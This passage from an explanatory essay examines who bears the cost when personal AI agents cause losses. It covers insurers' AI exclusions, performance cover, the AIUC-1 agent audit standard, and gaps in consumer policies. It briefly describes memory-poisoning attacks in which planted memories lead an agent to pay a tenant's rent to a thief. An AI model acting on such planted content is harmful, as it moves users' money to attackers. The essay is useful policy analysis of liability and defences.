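Of the four invented cases, the broadest exclusion would matter most to the user injured by the false medicine schedule, because the vendor's general liability policy might otherwise cover that injury. It would make almost no difference to the tenant, because these policies don't pay for purely financial loss. They also typically exclude electronic data from their definition of tangible property, which rules out cover for the photos, and many already exclude leaks of confidential information.

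For the tenant, the vendor's professional liability insurance matters more, since it can cover a customer's financial loss. W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, has drafted an "absolute" exclusion for such policies that applies to any actual or alleged use of AI. By November 2025, Berkley, AIG and Great American had asked state regulators to approve AI exclusions, although AIG said it had no plans to use its own. Approval only lets an insurer use the wording, and there appears to be no public count of policies that contain it.

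### Policies and standards for agents

Other insurers see a chance to sell the cover that these exclusions remove. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling cover through Lloyd's of London for companies whose AI tools perform badly. The policy pays out only if the tool does worse than it did when the insurer assessed it, for example by giving correct answers 85% of the time instead of 95%. A single mistake isn't enough, so a company probably couldn't claim if its agent sent one tenant's rent to a thief but worked perfectly for everyone else.

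The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, another start-up, combines insurance with a security standard for agents called AIUC-1. An agent must pass an independent audit and repeated technical tests, including attempts to manipulate it, and the results help insurers price the cover. Insurers once used safety testing for electrical goods in roughly the same way. ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, announced a policy based on the standard in early 2026. The approach could work well for personal agents if the tests cover memories planted in an attack that cause harm weeks later, which a single-session test would miss.

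These policies protect the business that sells or uses the agent. Its customers benefit only if they have a valid claim against it.

### Cover for the user's own loss

No widely sold consumer policy appears to cover memory poisoning by name, and more general cover fits it badly. Standard American home insurance covers unauthorised electronic transfers, often only up to $500, but excludes transfers by someone the customer entrusted with the card or access code. An insurer could argue, as a bank would under Regulation E, that the tenant had entrusted the agent with access.

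Personal cyber insurance has higher limits and sometimes covers online fraud. But some of these policies define fraud as deceiving the policyholder, so they have the same gap as the British refund scheme when the agent is deceived instead. American Express's purchase protection for agents comes closer to covering such losses, but it doesn't cover rent paid by bank transfer. An insurer could close most of these gaps by adding a sentence to the policy, but it would need a way to catch false claims, as a no-fault fund would.

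### How far the evidence applies to agents

Chip cards are probably the weakest precedent. The 2015 rule was easy to apply because a shop either had a chip terminal or it didn't, and every terminal followed the same technical standard. Personal agents have no equivalent. Two vendors could both claim to label each memory with its source, but one might lose the labels whenever its agent summarises its notes. A rule that excused any vendor with "source labels" would protect some that should be liable. The closest match to a chip terminal is a check that stops payments to a new account until the user has seen where the account number came from. An auditor could test that fairly easily. The check would still leave gaps, as chip cards did without a PIN, and thieves would try to get users to approve the new account.

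The British refund scheme is a better model because it made banks pay for the scams they failed to stop and let them choose their own defences. That suits a field in which the best defence may change within months. But vendors have fewer tools than banks, which can hold a payment, question the customer and close the thief's account.

The size of the British effect also suggests that the earlier example, in which a $2 million defence stopped three quarters of $12 million in yearly thefts, may be too optimistic. If the defence stopped only 21%, it would save about $2.5 million and barely be worth buying. Some of the thefts would then move to people who run OpenClaw at home, or to vendors outside the rule. However, British banks had been fighting these scams for years before the rule changed. Vendors that have done very little may improve more, as the worst-performing banks did.

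The burden of proof is the part of the cash machine precedent that carries over best. The tenant is much like a British bank customer in the 1980s, facing a company that holds all the records and says its system worked. A vendor that had to prove what its agent had in memory, and why, would have a reason to keep proper logs. American banks have had a similar burden for more than 40 years. The burden would be harder on vendors at first, because a language model's behaviour is less predictable than a cash machine's.

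Experience with the breach laws suggests that notifying users wouldn't do much by itself, particularly if the notice arrived after the rent money had been stolen. Reports to a regulator look more useful, because they would show how often these thefts happen and which vendors' users suffer them. Insurers need the same figures to set a sensible premium. But insurance only transfers liability that already exists. A vendor whose terms limit a claim to $100 has little reason to insure against a $3,000 theft, and its insurer has little reason to ask how the agent's memory works.
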